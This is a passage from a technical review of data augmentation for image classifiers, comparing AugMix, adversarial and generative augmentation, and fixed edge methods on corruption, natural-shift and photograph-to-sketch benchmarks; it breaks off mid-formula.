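### PAPT++: generating images that the classifier gets wrong

PAPT searches for new styles without checking whether they are difficult for the classifier. In *PAPT++*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) regard this as a weakness, because a generator can produce endless variety that the classifier already handles well. They therefore combine generation with adversarial search.

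PAPT++ first creates a set of reference images for each class. It trains the generator to produce images that match the class prompt, and also penalises too much similarity between images of the same class. Without this penalty, the generator might produce only a few typical elephants, for example, that match the prompt very well.

The method then alternates between two steps. It first keeps the classifier fixed and trains the generator to produce images with a high classification loss. The generator must still be able to remove noise from the reference images, which is supposed to keep objects such as elephants recognisable. The classifier then trains on these difficult images together with the original ones. In the generator, only a small set of added weights changes.

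Xu, Cheng and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on single-source and multi-source benchmarks, and good performance on corrupted images. They also prove an upper bound on the loss in the test domain, which depends partly on how well the images the generator can produce cover that domain. Coverage therefore remains a problem with a learned search, but it depends on the generator's range instead of the developer's guess about useful transformations.

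### Wrong labels and computing time

Adversarial methods alter images to make a classifier fail, and the surest way to do that with a picture of an elephant is to remove the elephant. If the altered picture keeps its label, the classifier learns to label pictures of empty savannah as elephants.

Each method has some indirect protection against this. Volpi and colleagues include an infinite penalty for changing an image's class, but their algorithm gives every altered image the label of its original, so the penalty never applies. Only the limit on feature distance remains, and those features come from the same imperfect network that is being trained. ALT relies on smooth images and few search steps. AugMix's images can also lose their meaning, but AugMix does not actively push them in that direction.

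Generated images can also have wrong labels, because the generator may draw the wrong thing. Xu, Cheng and colleagues warn that without reference images, PAPT++ could raise the loss by drifting away from the class or by filling the picture with distorted textures. Even an ordinary prompt for a rare bird may produce a different species. Li, Shi and colleagues found that simple rules for filtering out bad images help in some cases.

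The search also takes time. ALT runs the classifier on its altered images ten extra times for every batch. AdvST runs it up to 50 times for each altered photograph, although it stops early when the loss no longer changes much. Zhang and colleagues measured average training times on PACS of 1.9 hours for AdvST and 2.1 hours for the pixel-level method of Volpi and colleagues, so searching over a few strengths was no slower than searching over pixels.

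Diffusion models are slower still. The original procedure needs hundreds or thousands of steps to produce one image, though newer ones need far fewer. A developer can generate images once and reuse them for several classifiers, but not with PAPT++, which has to generate new images in every round because the difficult ones change as the classifier improves.

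## Do the gains depend on resemblance to the test images?

AugMix makes far fewer errors on corrupted photographs than ordinary training, although its operations include none of the test corruptions. Training on varied images may teach a network to ignore low-level detail in general, so that it also copes better with distortions nobody has thought of. Or the network might improve only on test images that resemble some of its altered training images, in which case a good score on ImageNet-C would not predict how well it handles other distortions.

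*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) found that resemblance to the test images explains much of the gain, though probably not all of it.

### Shifted copies that imitate blur

Mintun and colleagues began with a small experiment on CIFAR-10. They trained several networks, each with a single type of image operation, and overlaid several random versions of that operation as AugMix does. They tested the networks on motion blur, which was not among the operations. The networks trained with operations that move pixels did much better than an ordinary network, while those trained with colour operations did no better.

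Overlaid shifted copies of an image look like blur. When a camera moves during an exposure, the photograph is in effect an average of many copies of the scene, each shifted slightly further than the last. If the brightness jumps from 0 to 200 at a sharp edge, averaging five copies shifted by 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 pixels turns the jump into a ramp of 40, 80, 120, 160 and 200. Averaging three copies, shifted by 0, 2 and 4 pixels, gives a coarser version of the same ramp: 67, 67, 133, 133 and 200. AugMix averages three chains, some of which shift the image, so it can produce something close to motion blur without a blur operation. Excluding the test corruptions from training by name therefore doesn't guarantee that they are new to the network.

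### Minimal sample distance

To test this idea on other corruptions, Mintun and colleagues needed a measure of how similar an augmentation is to a corruption. They start with a network trained only with standard augmentation and use the outputs of its last hidden layer as features. For a transformation $t$, they measure how it changes these features on average over a sample of images:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

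Here $\hat f(x)$ is the list of features for image $x$. Two transformations are similar if they change the features in nearly the same way, even if they alter different pixels. For example, solarising an image is similar to adding impulse noise because both put bright pixels into the picture.

An augmentation method produces many different transformations, and comparing their average with the average corruption is a poor way to predict the error. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in the training images fell, the distance between the two averages grew steadily, but the error stayed low until the share was almost zero. Networks are good at memorising rare examples, so a small number of training images with impulse noise was enough to keep the error low.

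Mintun and colleagues therefore use the nearest transformation instead of the average one. They draw a large set $\mathbb{A}$ of transformations from the augmentation method and define the minimal sample distance as

$$d_{MSD} = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A}} \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \big\|$$

where $c$ stands for random draws of the corruption. In their experiments, $\mathbb{A}$ contains 100,000 transformations.

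Suppose a corruption sits at 10 on a number line. One augmentation method produces transformations between 4 and 6, and another produces them everywhere between −20 and 20. The first method's average is 5 and the second's is 0, so the first is closer by that measure. But the first method's nearest transformation is still 4 away from the corruption, while the second method produces some almost exactly at 10. A broad method can therefore produce transformations close to many different corruptions, even if its average is far from all of them.

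### 512 combinations of operations

AugMix has nine operations, which form $2^9 = 512$ possible subsets. Mintun and colleagues used these subsets to compare the minimal sample distance to each corruption in CIFAR-10-C with the error after training. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when ranking the subsets by distance gives the same order as ranking them by error.

The correlation exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. It was highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86), and lowest for pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Mintun and colleagues suspect that their features represent brightness poorly because brightness varies so much between ordinary images. Features from a different type of network gave similar results.

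These correlations don't prove that resemblance causes the improvement. Adding operations to a set makes the images more varied and also tends to bring the nearest transformation closer to any given corruption, so the variety could be what lowers the error. Two further results count against that explanation. Adding sideways shifts greatly reduced the distance to motion blur but hardly changed the distance to impulse noise, while adding solarising did the opposite, and the errors changed in line with the distances.

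Mintun and colleagues got the other result by deliberately reducing the variety of transformations. They drew 100,000 from AugMix, sorted them by their distance to the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, and trained networks on small fixed subsets, without the consistency loss. An ordinary training run uses about five million different transformations. About 1,000 random ones worked just as well, and the 100 or so closest to the test corruptions beat the full method. This suggests that variety isn't all that matters, because otherwise 100 transformations should have done much worse than five million.

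Training only on the transformations closest to the test images improved accuracy by about one percentage point, whereas training only on the most distant ones reduced it by about five. When designing an augmentation method, it is therefore important to include some images similar to the test images, but much less important to include a lot of them.

### Corruptions chosen to look different

If resemblance matters this much, methods that do well on ImageNet-C should lose part of their advantage on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built two test sets to check this, CIFAR-10-$\overline{C}$ and ImageNet-$\overline{C}$ (pronounced "C-bar"):

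1. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online. These included warps, blurs, colour distortions, noise and patterns that hide parts of the picture.
2. They assembled 100,000 candidate test sets of ten corruptions each. The average error of an ordinary network on each candidate had to be within one percentage point of its error on the old benchmark, so that the new test would not simply be harder.
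3. For each new corruption, they measured the distance to the nearest old corruption.
4. They kept the ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance between the new and old sets.

They fixed this procedure before looking at any augmentation method's results, so they did not select corruptions because AugMix fails on them. The ten corruptions for ImageNet include checkerboards, concentric waves, sparkles and the rippling distortion of light seen through water.

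The errors below are plain averages for a ResNet-50, not the mean corruption error, which divides by AlexNet's errors. Patch Gaussian adds noise to random square patches of an image, and ANT trains on noise that a second network has learned to make difficult.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
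| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Repainted images | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every augmentation method did worse on the new corruptions, while the ordinary network did about equally well on both sets. On CIFAR-10, AugMix's error rose from 11.1% to 16.0%, while the ordinary network's went from 27.0% to 27.1%.

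The new corruptions might still be harder in some way that an ordinary ResNet-50 doesn't reveal. As a control, Mintun and colleagues tested five networks that don't owe their robustness mainly to augmentation:

| Network | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt pre-trained on Instagram images | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.7% | 53.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 with Noisy Student | 52.1% | 52.2% |
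| Small vision transformer | 44.5% | 41.1% |
| ResNeSt-50 | 44.4% | 41.6% |

Three of the five did better on the new set, and the other two did slightly worse. Noisy Student, a training procedure that combines augmentation with other changes, improved EfficientNet by 3.6 points on the old corruptions but only 1.2 on the new ones, the same pattern as in the first table. The Instagram network may also have had an advantage on the old set because its training images probably contained similar corruptions, which is the reason Li and colleagues give.

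### How much of the gain is general

Resemblance to the benchmark doesn't fully explain AugMix's gains. AugMix kept 60% of its gain on ImageNet and 70% on CIFAR-10 when tested on new corruptions that Mintun and colleagues had chosen to differ from the benchmark's. Patch Gaussian had the same error as AugMix on ImageNet-C but kept only an eighth of its own gain on the new corruptions. Two methods with equal scores on one benchmark can therefore differ greatly in how much they help elsewhere.

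Mintun and colleagues attribute this difference to breadth, since a method that produces many kinds of change is more likely to produce one that resembles a new corruption. Modas and colleagues likewise attribute PRIME's lead over AugMix to its transformations covering a larger space of corruptions. But breadth doesn't explain everything. Repainting images also produces very varied pictures, yet training on them kept only a third of its gain. Mintun and colleagues suggest that repainting mostly helps with fine-grained distortions, which are rarer in the new set.

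AugMix's gains also vary widely between corruptions. Almost half of its gain on the new ImageNet set comes from blue noise, on which the error fell from 68.6% to 43.2%. Mintun and colleagues concede that blue noise is conceptually similar to impulse noise, so it may be less distant than their measure indicated. AugMix barely helped with sparkles and slightly increased the error on two other corruptions. Without blue noise and checkerboards, its error was 54.3%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training. This three-point gain on mostly unfamiliar corruptions is probably a better estimate of AugMix's general benefit than the nine-point gain on ImageNet-C.

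### A theory of general robustness

Yoo and Yoon (2025) argue in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* that augmentation can help with any kind of change in the images. In their theory, the gains depend on producing many slightly altered versions of the original image, not on producing images close to the test set.

Their argument has three steps. A small change to an image can have the same effect on a network's output as a small change to its weights. If training achieves a low loss on all images near the originals, the loss should therefore also stay low when the weights change slightly. Such a setting of the weights is called a flat minimum, and earlier theoretical work links flat minima to better performance on new distributions. The result is a bound of this form:

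$$\text{test loss} < \text{loss on augmented images} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,Div(D, T) + \text{complexity term}$$

$Div(D,T)$ measures how much the training distribution $D$ and the test distribution $T$ differ, on a scale from 0 to 2. Covering a wider neighbourhood of each image shrinks the complexity term but doesn't change the divergence. If some rule could perfectly separate training images from test images, the divergence would be 2 and the bound would allow a loss of 1 or more, so the error rate could be 100%. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for large shifts, and it can't show that resemblance is unimportant.

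The experiments only partly support the theory. On CIFAR-100, Yoo and Yoon measured the share of altered images that stay within a small distance of the original. It was 2% for AugMix, 0.6% for RandAugment, 0.1% for PixMix, and zero for DeepAugment and StyleAug, which repaints images in random styles. As the theory predicts, the first three reduced the error on corrupted images and the last two increased it. But PixMix had the fewest close images of the three and the lowest error, 35.1% compared with 42.6% for AugMix. StyleAug also had the best accuracy on PACS, 83.7% compared with 79.8% for ordinary training and 82.1% for AugMix. Three of the four PACS domains are art paintings, cartoons and sketches, so resemblance to the test images explains this result better than closeness to the original.

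Yoo and Yoon also tested AugMix on the CIFAR corruptions of Mintun and colleagues, and report that it cut the error on the CIFAR-10 set from 8.1% to 1.7%. These numbers are hard to interpret because an ordinary network had an error of 27.1% in Mintun and colleagues' own experiment, and AugMix networks usually misclassify about 5% of even the clean images. The two papers therefore seem to have measured different things.

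### From synthetic corruptions to real photographs

All the corruptions discussed so far are generated by software. Two groups of researchers disagree about whether gains on these corruptions carry over to natural shifts, meaning differences between unmodified images.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions and found little or no transfer. Their main point is about measurement. Networks that do better on ordinary test images usually do better on shifted ones as well, so a higher score under a shift may only reflect a better classifier. They therefore define effective robustness as

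$$\rho(f) = acc_2(f) - \beta(acc_1(f))$$

Here $acc_1$ is a network's accuracy on the ordinary test set and $acc_2$ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy expected of a standard network with the same ordinary accuracy, and Taori and colleagues estimated it from 78 such networks. If standard networks that score 80% on the ordinary test usually score 70% on the shifted one, a network that scores 80% and 73% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

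One of their natural shifts is ImageNetV2, a new test set that other researchers collected by repeating the procedure used for ImageNet. Effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24. The individual networks show why:

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy on corruptions | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
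| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.8 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 77.5% | 50.8% | −0.5 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 76.7% | 53.9% | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.1 |
| ResNeXt-101, ordinary | 79.3% | 49.7% | −0.3 |
| ResNeXt-101, pre-trained on Instagram images | 82.7% | 60.8% | 1.6 |

AugMix added nine points on corrupted images but almost nothing on ImageNetV2. Only training on much larger and more diverse image collections consistently helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small. Some networks trained on far more data showed no benefit.

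Hendrycks and colleagues responded to an earlier version of this work in *The Many Faces of Robustness* and reached the opposite conclusion. Augmentation had helped on naturally blurry photographs and on the paintings and other renditions in ImageNet-R. Combining AugMix with DeepAugment lowered the ImageNet-R error to 53.2%, 5.7 points below AugMix alone. They called their findings a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. They also pointed to evidence that ImageNetV2 has statistical biases, and that correcting for these would shrink the drop in accuracy from 11–14 points to 3.6.

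Their other results were less favourable. In a test with photographs of clothing, they varied the size of the garments, how much of them was hidden, the viewpoint and the zoom. AugMix raised the average score under these changes from 55.1 to 57.3, but raised the score on unchanged photographs slightly more, from 77.6 to 80.4. By the standard of Taori and colleagues, AugMix improved the classifier without making it more robust.

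Taori and colleagues then added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment networks to their own tests. They confirmed that a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scores 10.2 points higher on ImageNet-R than its ordinary accuracy would predict. But they found no effective robustness from DeepAugment on ImageNetV2 or on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied scenes.

The two groups thus agree on most of the measurements but disagree about which shifts should represent the real world. Mintun and colleagues suggest, without testing this on real images, that gains carry over when the real shift resembles the synthetic one. This explanation fits both sets of results. Real blur looks like artificial blur, and many renditions in ImageNet-R differ from photographs in texture and colour, which augmentation also changes. ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary photographs, so there is no obvious visual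 change for an augmentation to imitate.

This also explains why correlations between benchmarks can mislead. Taori and colleagues found that networks robust to changes in brightness tended to do better on ImageNetV2, but training on such changes did not produce that benefit. They also tested a network trained on changes in colour saturation. Under those changes it lost only 1 point of accuracy, while an ordinary network lost 12, but on neighbouring video frames it lost 18 points and the ordinary network lost 19.

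### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene on images with the 15 standard synthetic corruptions and on photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow. Average scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.76, which Agnihotri and colleagues regard as good enough for comparing networks.

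The correlations for single conditions varied much more. The correlation between artificial and real snow was 0.87, even though the two look different to people, but for fog it was only 0.35. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.68. Artificial changes in brightness predicted performance at night poorly (0.27). A corruption's name, or its appearance to a person, is therefore an unreliable guide to whether it affects a network as a real condition does. The study did not adjust for accuracy on clear images, so part of the overall correlation may arise only because good networks do well on both tests.

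In *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* (October 2026), Grooten and Vanschoren compared two augmentations more directly. They trained two vision-language-action models, $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.5, by trial and error on simulated tabletop tasks. These models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The overlay augmentation blended each camera image with a random photograph, and the shift augmentation moved the image by up to 10 pixels. They then tested the models on tasks with changed textures, lighting, object layout, camera position or sensor noise. The table gives success rates for the three changes where the results differed most, and the average over all five.

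| Model and augmentation | Object layout | Camera position | Sensor noise | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$, none | 92.2% | 45.7% | 40.7% | 73.9% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, overlay | 93.0% | 55.1% | 67.8% | 81.7% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, shift | 92.2% | 57.7% | 54.4% | 78.9% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, both | 91.4% | 48.4% | 49.3% | 75.9% |
| GR00T N1.5, none | 62.3% | 39.4% | 50.4% | 66.0% |
| GR00T N1.5, overlay | 61.6% | 34.0% | 59.3% | 66.0% |
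| GR00T N1.5, shift | 77.1% | 58.8% | 58.4% | 76.0% |
| GR00T N1.5, both | 67.5% | 42.3% | 55.8% | 69.0% |

Grooten and Vanschoren conclude that each augmentation helps most with the change it resembles. Overlay alters the image's appearance, and its largest gain for both models was on sensor noise. Shift alters the framing, and its largest gains on GR00T N1.5 were on camera position and object layout. The result for shift on $\pi_{0.5}$ doesn't quite fit, because the gain was slightly larger on sensor noise (13.7 points) than on camera position (12.0). Shift still did better than overlay on camera position for both models.

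The setting differs from image classification in that only the critic, the part of the system that estimates how well a task is going, received altered images during training. When the part that chooses the movements received them too, training collapsed. The visual part of each model was frozen, so the augmentations couldn't change its features directly. Each configuration had only one training run. The study therefore offers supporting evidence that resemblance matters, but it doesn't test how AugMix works.

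### Choosing a transformation set

When the test conditions are unknown, these findings favour a broad set of transformations. In Mintun and colleagues' subset experiment, performance fell by about five points when the set contained only distant transformations, and by about one point when the closest ones were diluted with many others. An operation that is useless for most corruptions can therefore be worth including if it might resemble a few of them. This reasoning applies only to changes that the set can produce, and it can imitate blur much better than sketches.

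When the developer knows how the test images will differ, a targeted transformation is usually better. *D-GAP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two examples. For photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, researchers paste the animals onto other backgrounds, because each camera always shows the same place. For tissue samples from different hospitals, they vary the colours of the chemical stains but leave the shapes of the cells alone. Both require expert knowledge, and the first also requires an outline of each animal. Wang and colleagues avoid these requirements by mixing the training images with unlabelled images from the test domain, so their method is a form of domain adaptation.

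As an intermediate approach, Grooten and Vanschoren recommend finding the kind of change that a model handles worst and picking an augmentation that alters the same property. This requires less knowledge than designing a transformation for one dataset, but it still requires test examples of each kind of change. Because those examples guide the choice of augmentation, the developer needs different ones to measure the result.

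Mintun and colleagues propose a similar rule for research, that a method's settings should be chosen on one group of corruptions and its results reported on another that looks different. They compare the augmentations to a training set and the corruptions to a test set. Both are tiny, with around ten basic operations and 15 corruptions, so researchers can easily fit a method to the benchmark by accident.

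Some researchers now check whether their training augmentations overlap with the test shifts. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) describes a system for spotting abnormal images and tests it on zoomed-out and brightness-altered pictures. One version was trained with augmentations that included both changes, and a second was trained without those two changes. The first did better on unaltered images, but the paper bases its conclusions about robustness on the second. The second version's training still included blur and noise, which the paper acknowledges may have contributed to its robustness.

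## Why photographs to sketches is hard to cover

Averaging a few shifted copies of a photograph produces something like motion blur, which helps to explain why AugMix works on blurred images. It is much harder to see how simple operations could produce a sketch. As part of their case for learned transformations, Gokhale and colleagues argue that pre-defined augmentations alone may not be varied enough for large semantic shifts, such as when a model trained on photographs has to recognise sketches.

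Fixed sets of augmentations largely don't produce sketches, but they may still help a model generalize to sketches, and searching for augmentations may not work much better.

### What a sketch changes

Someone who sketches an elephant from a photograph makes at least five changes. They leave out the colours, the shading that makes the body look round, and usually the background. They keep perhaps a few dozen lines from the photograph's thousands of edges, such as the outline, an eye and some folds of skin. The proportions also change, because people don't draw with a camera's accuracy.

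*Capturing Non-Linear Human Perspective in Line Drawings* (2025) illustrates how irregular this last change is. It presents a method that learns, from one 3D shape and one sketch of it, how the artist's lines depart from exact perspective. The learned rule may apply only to that artist or that shape, and learning a single rule from several examples made the results less expressive. The paper covers design sketches of manufactured objects, but drawings of animals are unlikely to be more regular. No single distortion of a photograph would therefore reproduce the way people draw.

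AugMix and random filters can produce very little of this:

| Change in a sketch | AugMix | One random filter |
|---|---|---|
| Colour disappears | Changes tones, but colours remain | Replaces colours with other colours |
| Shading disappears | Merges some neighbouring shades | Only in very rare draws |
| Background disappears | No | No, because it treats the whole image alike |
| Only a few lines remain | No | Can emphasise edges, but can't choose among them |
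| Proportions change | Tilts or stretches the whole image | No |

AugMix comes closest to a sketch with posterising, but a posterised elephant is still a dark shape on a lighter background, whereas a sketched one is as white as the paper around it. AugMix then blends the result with the original photograph, which brings back some of the colour and shading. Its shears change proportions, but they slant everything in the image by the same amount, while an artist might lengthen only the elephant's trunk.

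### How often a random filter removes flat areas

The filter case is less obvious, because some filters turn a photograph into something like a line drawing. They output zero where the image is uniform and respond strongly where it changes. A random filter could do this by chance. Xu and colleagues don't calculate how often that happens, but their settings are enough to estimate it.

In a flat area, every pixel under the filter has the same colour $(r, g, b)$. The new red value is then

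$$r_{new} = S_{rr}\,r + S_{rg}\,g + S_{rb}\,b$$

where $S_{rg}$, for example, is the sum of all the weights that connect the old green channel to the new red one. The new green and blue values have three such sums each, which makes nine in total. For flat areas of every colour to turn into the same blank paper, all nine sums have to be close to zero.

For a filter $k$ pixels wide, each sum adds up $k^2$ independent weights with a variance of $1/(3k^2)$, so its own variance is

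$$k^2 \cdot \frac{1}{3k^2} = \frac{1}{3}$$

This is the same for every filter size, so larger filters are no more likely to remove flat areas than small ones. The standard deviation is about 0.58, and the chance that one sum lies between −0.1 and 0.1 is about 13.7%. The chance that all nine do is

$$0.1375^9 \approx 1.8 \times 10^{-8}$$

or about twice in 100 million draws. In their PACS experiments with AlexNet, Xu and colleagues trained for 50,000 steps with 128 images each, which is 6.4 million images. Even with a new filter for every image, most training runs would never include such a filter. If it did turn up with a width of one pixel, it would erase the lines as well, because a one-pixel filter can't detect a difference between neighbours. The blending variant makes sketch-like images rarer still, since it usually puts much of the photograph back.

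The estimate applies when flat areas of every colour must vanish. In a purely grey photograph, the three old channels are equal, so flat areas vanish when the filter weights for each new channel sum to nearly zero. Each sum has a variance of 1, and all three fall within 0.1 of zero about once in 2,000 draws. The odds for a grey elephant on pale ground are somewhere between these two cases. Such images would still make up a tiny part of the training set, although Mintun and colleagues showed that a small share of relevant images can be enough.

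### Choosing which lines to draw

A developer could choose an edge filter by hand instead of drawing one at random. A common choice has 8 in the centre and −1 in the eight surrounding positions, so its weights add up to zero. Next to a straight vertical boundary between two flat areas, its response is three times the difference in brightness. The response is therefore 0.3 where an elephant's back differs from a hazy sky by 0.1, and 3 where a shadow on the ground differs from the sunlit grass by 1. An artist would draw the back and leave out the shadow, but the filter responds ten times more strongly to the shadow's edge, so any cut-off low enough to keep the back also keeps the shadow.

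Xu and colleagues included an edge-type filter among their controls. It was a fixed filter three pixels wide, which they used as an augmentation in place of the random ones. They trained AlexNet on photographs, art paintings and cartoons from PACS and tested it on sketches:

| Training | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.3% |
| Fixed edge-type filter | 55.4% |
| Greyscale images in training and testing | 60.1% |
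| Random brightness, contrast and saturation | 62.4% |
| Random convolutions, blending variant | 69.7% |

Random filters added 14 points, although their output almost never looks like a drawing. The filter whose output looks most like a drawing made no difference. Removing colour from all the images helped less than changing colours at random, but the results varied by a few points between runs.

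On digits, however, the same edge-type filter raised average accuracy on the unseen collections from 53.5% to 63.6%. Image size may explain the difference. In a digit image 32 pixels wide, the finest details are the edges of the strokes, which matter for recognizing the digit. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, a three-pixel filter responds mostly to fur, grass and other fine texture.

A more elaborate fixed procedure can do better. Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum (2022), in *Edge Augmentation for Large-Scale Sketch Recognition without Sketches*, turn photographs into thin black-and-white line images and train only on those. For each photograph, the procedure does the following:

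1. Pick one of three edge detectors at random and apply it.
2. Rotate, crop and flip the result slightly.
3. Thin each edge to a narrow line.
4. Estimate a threshold $t$ for this image, using one of five standard methods at random. Keep every edge stronger than $1.5t$, and keep edges between $0.5t$ and $1.5t$ only if they connect to a stronger one.
5. Delete fragments of fewer than ten pixels.

With $t = 0.4$, an edge of strength 0.7 stays, and one of strength 0.3 stays only if it continues a stronger edge. This can keep the faint part of an elephant's back where it joins a clearer outline. Efthymiadis and colleagues found that no fixed threshold works across many kinds of photograph and object. Choosing the method at random also varies the amount of detail, much as artists vary it in their sketches.

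The edge detectors were trained on 200 photographs in which people had marked the boundaries between regions, so they reflect some human judgement about which edges matter. The procedure uses no sketches in training, yet Efthymiadis and colleagues report a relative improvement of more than 20% over general single-source methods.

This is strong evidence that such a large shift can be handled without a search, since every step is fixed before the classifier's training begins. But the developers knew that the test images would be sketches, knowledge that the single-source problem normally rules out. They also chose classes that people can tell apart by shape, and merged those that people can't, such as Indian and African elephants. The line images still have the photograph's proportions, and often some of its background.

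The same researchers later dropped the assumption that the test images are sketches. Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum (2024), in *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization*, train one network on photographs together with their line images, and extract lines from the test images too. If $p_I$ is the probability of a class based on the test image and $p_S$ the probability based on its lines, the combined score is

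$$p_I^{\,w}\; p_S^{\,1-w}$$

with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. This changes the problem in a useful way. The training procedure no longer has to turn photographs into sketches, because both now pass through the same edge detector and come out looking more alike. The network can still use colour and texture when the test image has them.

### The results on PACS

Gokhale and colleagues tested their claim by training a ResNet-18 on one PACS domain at a time. The table shows the three tests of models trained on photographs, and the two tests on sketches of models trained on other domains. ALT, their own method, searches for the weights of a small network that alters images.

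| Training | Photo to art | Photo to cartoon | Photo to sketch | Art to sketch | Cartoon to sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.1% | 23.6% | 29.1% | 49.0% | 60.7% |
| AugMix | 67.3% | 26.8% | 41.4% | 54.6% | 66.7% |
| RandConv | 61.3% | 37.6% | 50.5% | 60.5% | 72.9% |
| RandConv and AugMix | 65.5% | 39.3% | 40.9% | 62.5% | 71.3% |
| ALT alone | 68.8% | 43.4% | 50.8% | 63.8% | 74.4% |
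| ALT with RandConv | 68.4% | 43.4% | 55.2% | 65.8% | 75.1% |
| ALT with AugMix | 68.5% | 43.5% | 53.3% | 68.2% | 74.2% |

Networks trained on photographs in the ordinary way classified 29.1% of sketches correctly. AugMix raised this by 12 points and RandConv by 21, although neither produces anything like a sketch. (The paper's appendix gives AugMix only 36.3%, which would still be a gain of seven points.) These are large improvements, but they leave most of the problem unsolved. In the same experiments, networks trained on sketches classified about 94% of sketches correctly, so sketches are not too hard for a ResNet-18. RandConv closed about a third of the gap between 29.1% and 94%, and ALT with RandConv closed about two fifths.

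The search by itself added almost nothing on sketches. ALT alone was 0.3 points ahead of RandConv, which is too little to show an improvement when the standard deviation over five runs was 9.0 points for RandConv and 2.9 for ALT. The search may have made accuracy more consistent between runs. The lack of a clear gain is unsurprising, since ALT can't select lines or change proportions either.

ALT's clearer advantages over RandConv were on art paintings and cartoons. RandConv did slightly worse than ordinary training on paintings, probably because paintings keep much of the colour and shading of photographs, and a network that ignores these loses useful information. When sketches were the training domain, RandConv did better than ALT, averaging 54.1% on the other three domains compared with 50.0% for ALT alone.

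Combining ALT with RandConv gave the best result from photographs to sketches, about five points above either method alone. Combining RandConv with AugMix gave 40.9%, well below RandConv alone. Gokhale and colleagues take this as evidence that ALT's search matters, because adding a second fixed set of augmentations to RandConv did not bring the same benefit. Results vary too much between runs for the sketch comparison alone to show whether they are right. Over all twelve pairs of domains, ALT with RandConv averaged 64.2% and RandConv with AugMix 61.7%, a real but modest advantage for ALT.

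### Fixed operations with a different training procedure

Two later papers show that fixed operations can give much higher accuracy on sketches when the rest of the training changes. Cho and Chunara (2025), in *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, trained an AlexNet on the photographs in PACS. RandAugment raised accuracy on sketches from 42.0% to 57.5%. They then kept the same operations but, from time to time, averaged the 80% of weights that had changed most with their values in an earlier copy of the network. Accuracy rose to 70.2%, compared with 65.0% for the best method with learned augmentations in their comparison.

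*Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (Heidari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts standard image operations into five fixed groups of three. One group rotates, shifts and shears the image, and another sharpens it, changes its contrast and blanks out a patch. A small additional network learns to summarise the style of a batch of images and to rescale the classifier's features based on that summary. Training also penalises changes in the prediction under small worst-case alterations of the pixels.

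With a ResNet-18 trained on photographs, this method reached 69.5% on sketches. AdvST, which searches for the strengths of similar operations, reached 67.7%. The difference is about as large as the variation between runs, so a fixed set of operations did as well as a searched one.

None of the operations in these two papers draws lines or removes a background. Cho and Chunara's 13-point gain came without any change to the set of transformations. A low score on sketches can therefore mean that the altered images were too unlike sketches, or that the network made poor use of them. But baselines differ a good deal between papers, so only comparisons within one paper are safe.

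PACS also makes the problem look easier than it is, because it has only seven classes and a random guess is right 14% of the time. DomainNet has 345 classes. When Zhang and colleagues trained on its real photographs and tested on its sketches, ordinary training reached 26.3% accuracy, AugMix 29.8%, RandAugment 30.4% and AdvST 31.0%. Their own learning-rate method, applied to AdvST, reached 33.7%. Every method beat ordinary training, but the best gained only 7.4 points and still misclassified two thirds of the sketches. Accuracy on the much cruder quickdraw images was below 7%.

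A larger network does not solve the problem either. When trained on the photographs in PACS with Zhang and colleagues' method, a ResNet-18 averaged 65.1% accuracy on the other three domains, and a ResNet-152, which has over eight times as many layers, averaged 67.6%.

### Why ignoring texture helps without resemblance

If random filters almost never produce a sketch, the likely explanation for their 21-point gain is Xu and colleagues' theory that the network learns to rely less on texture and colour, which sketches mostly lack.

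Suppose a very simple classifier scores an image as

$$f = w_s\, s + w_t\, t$$

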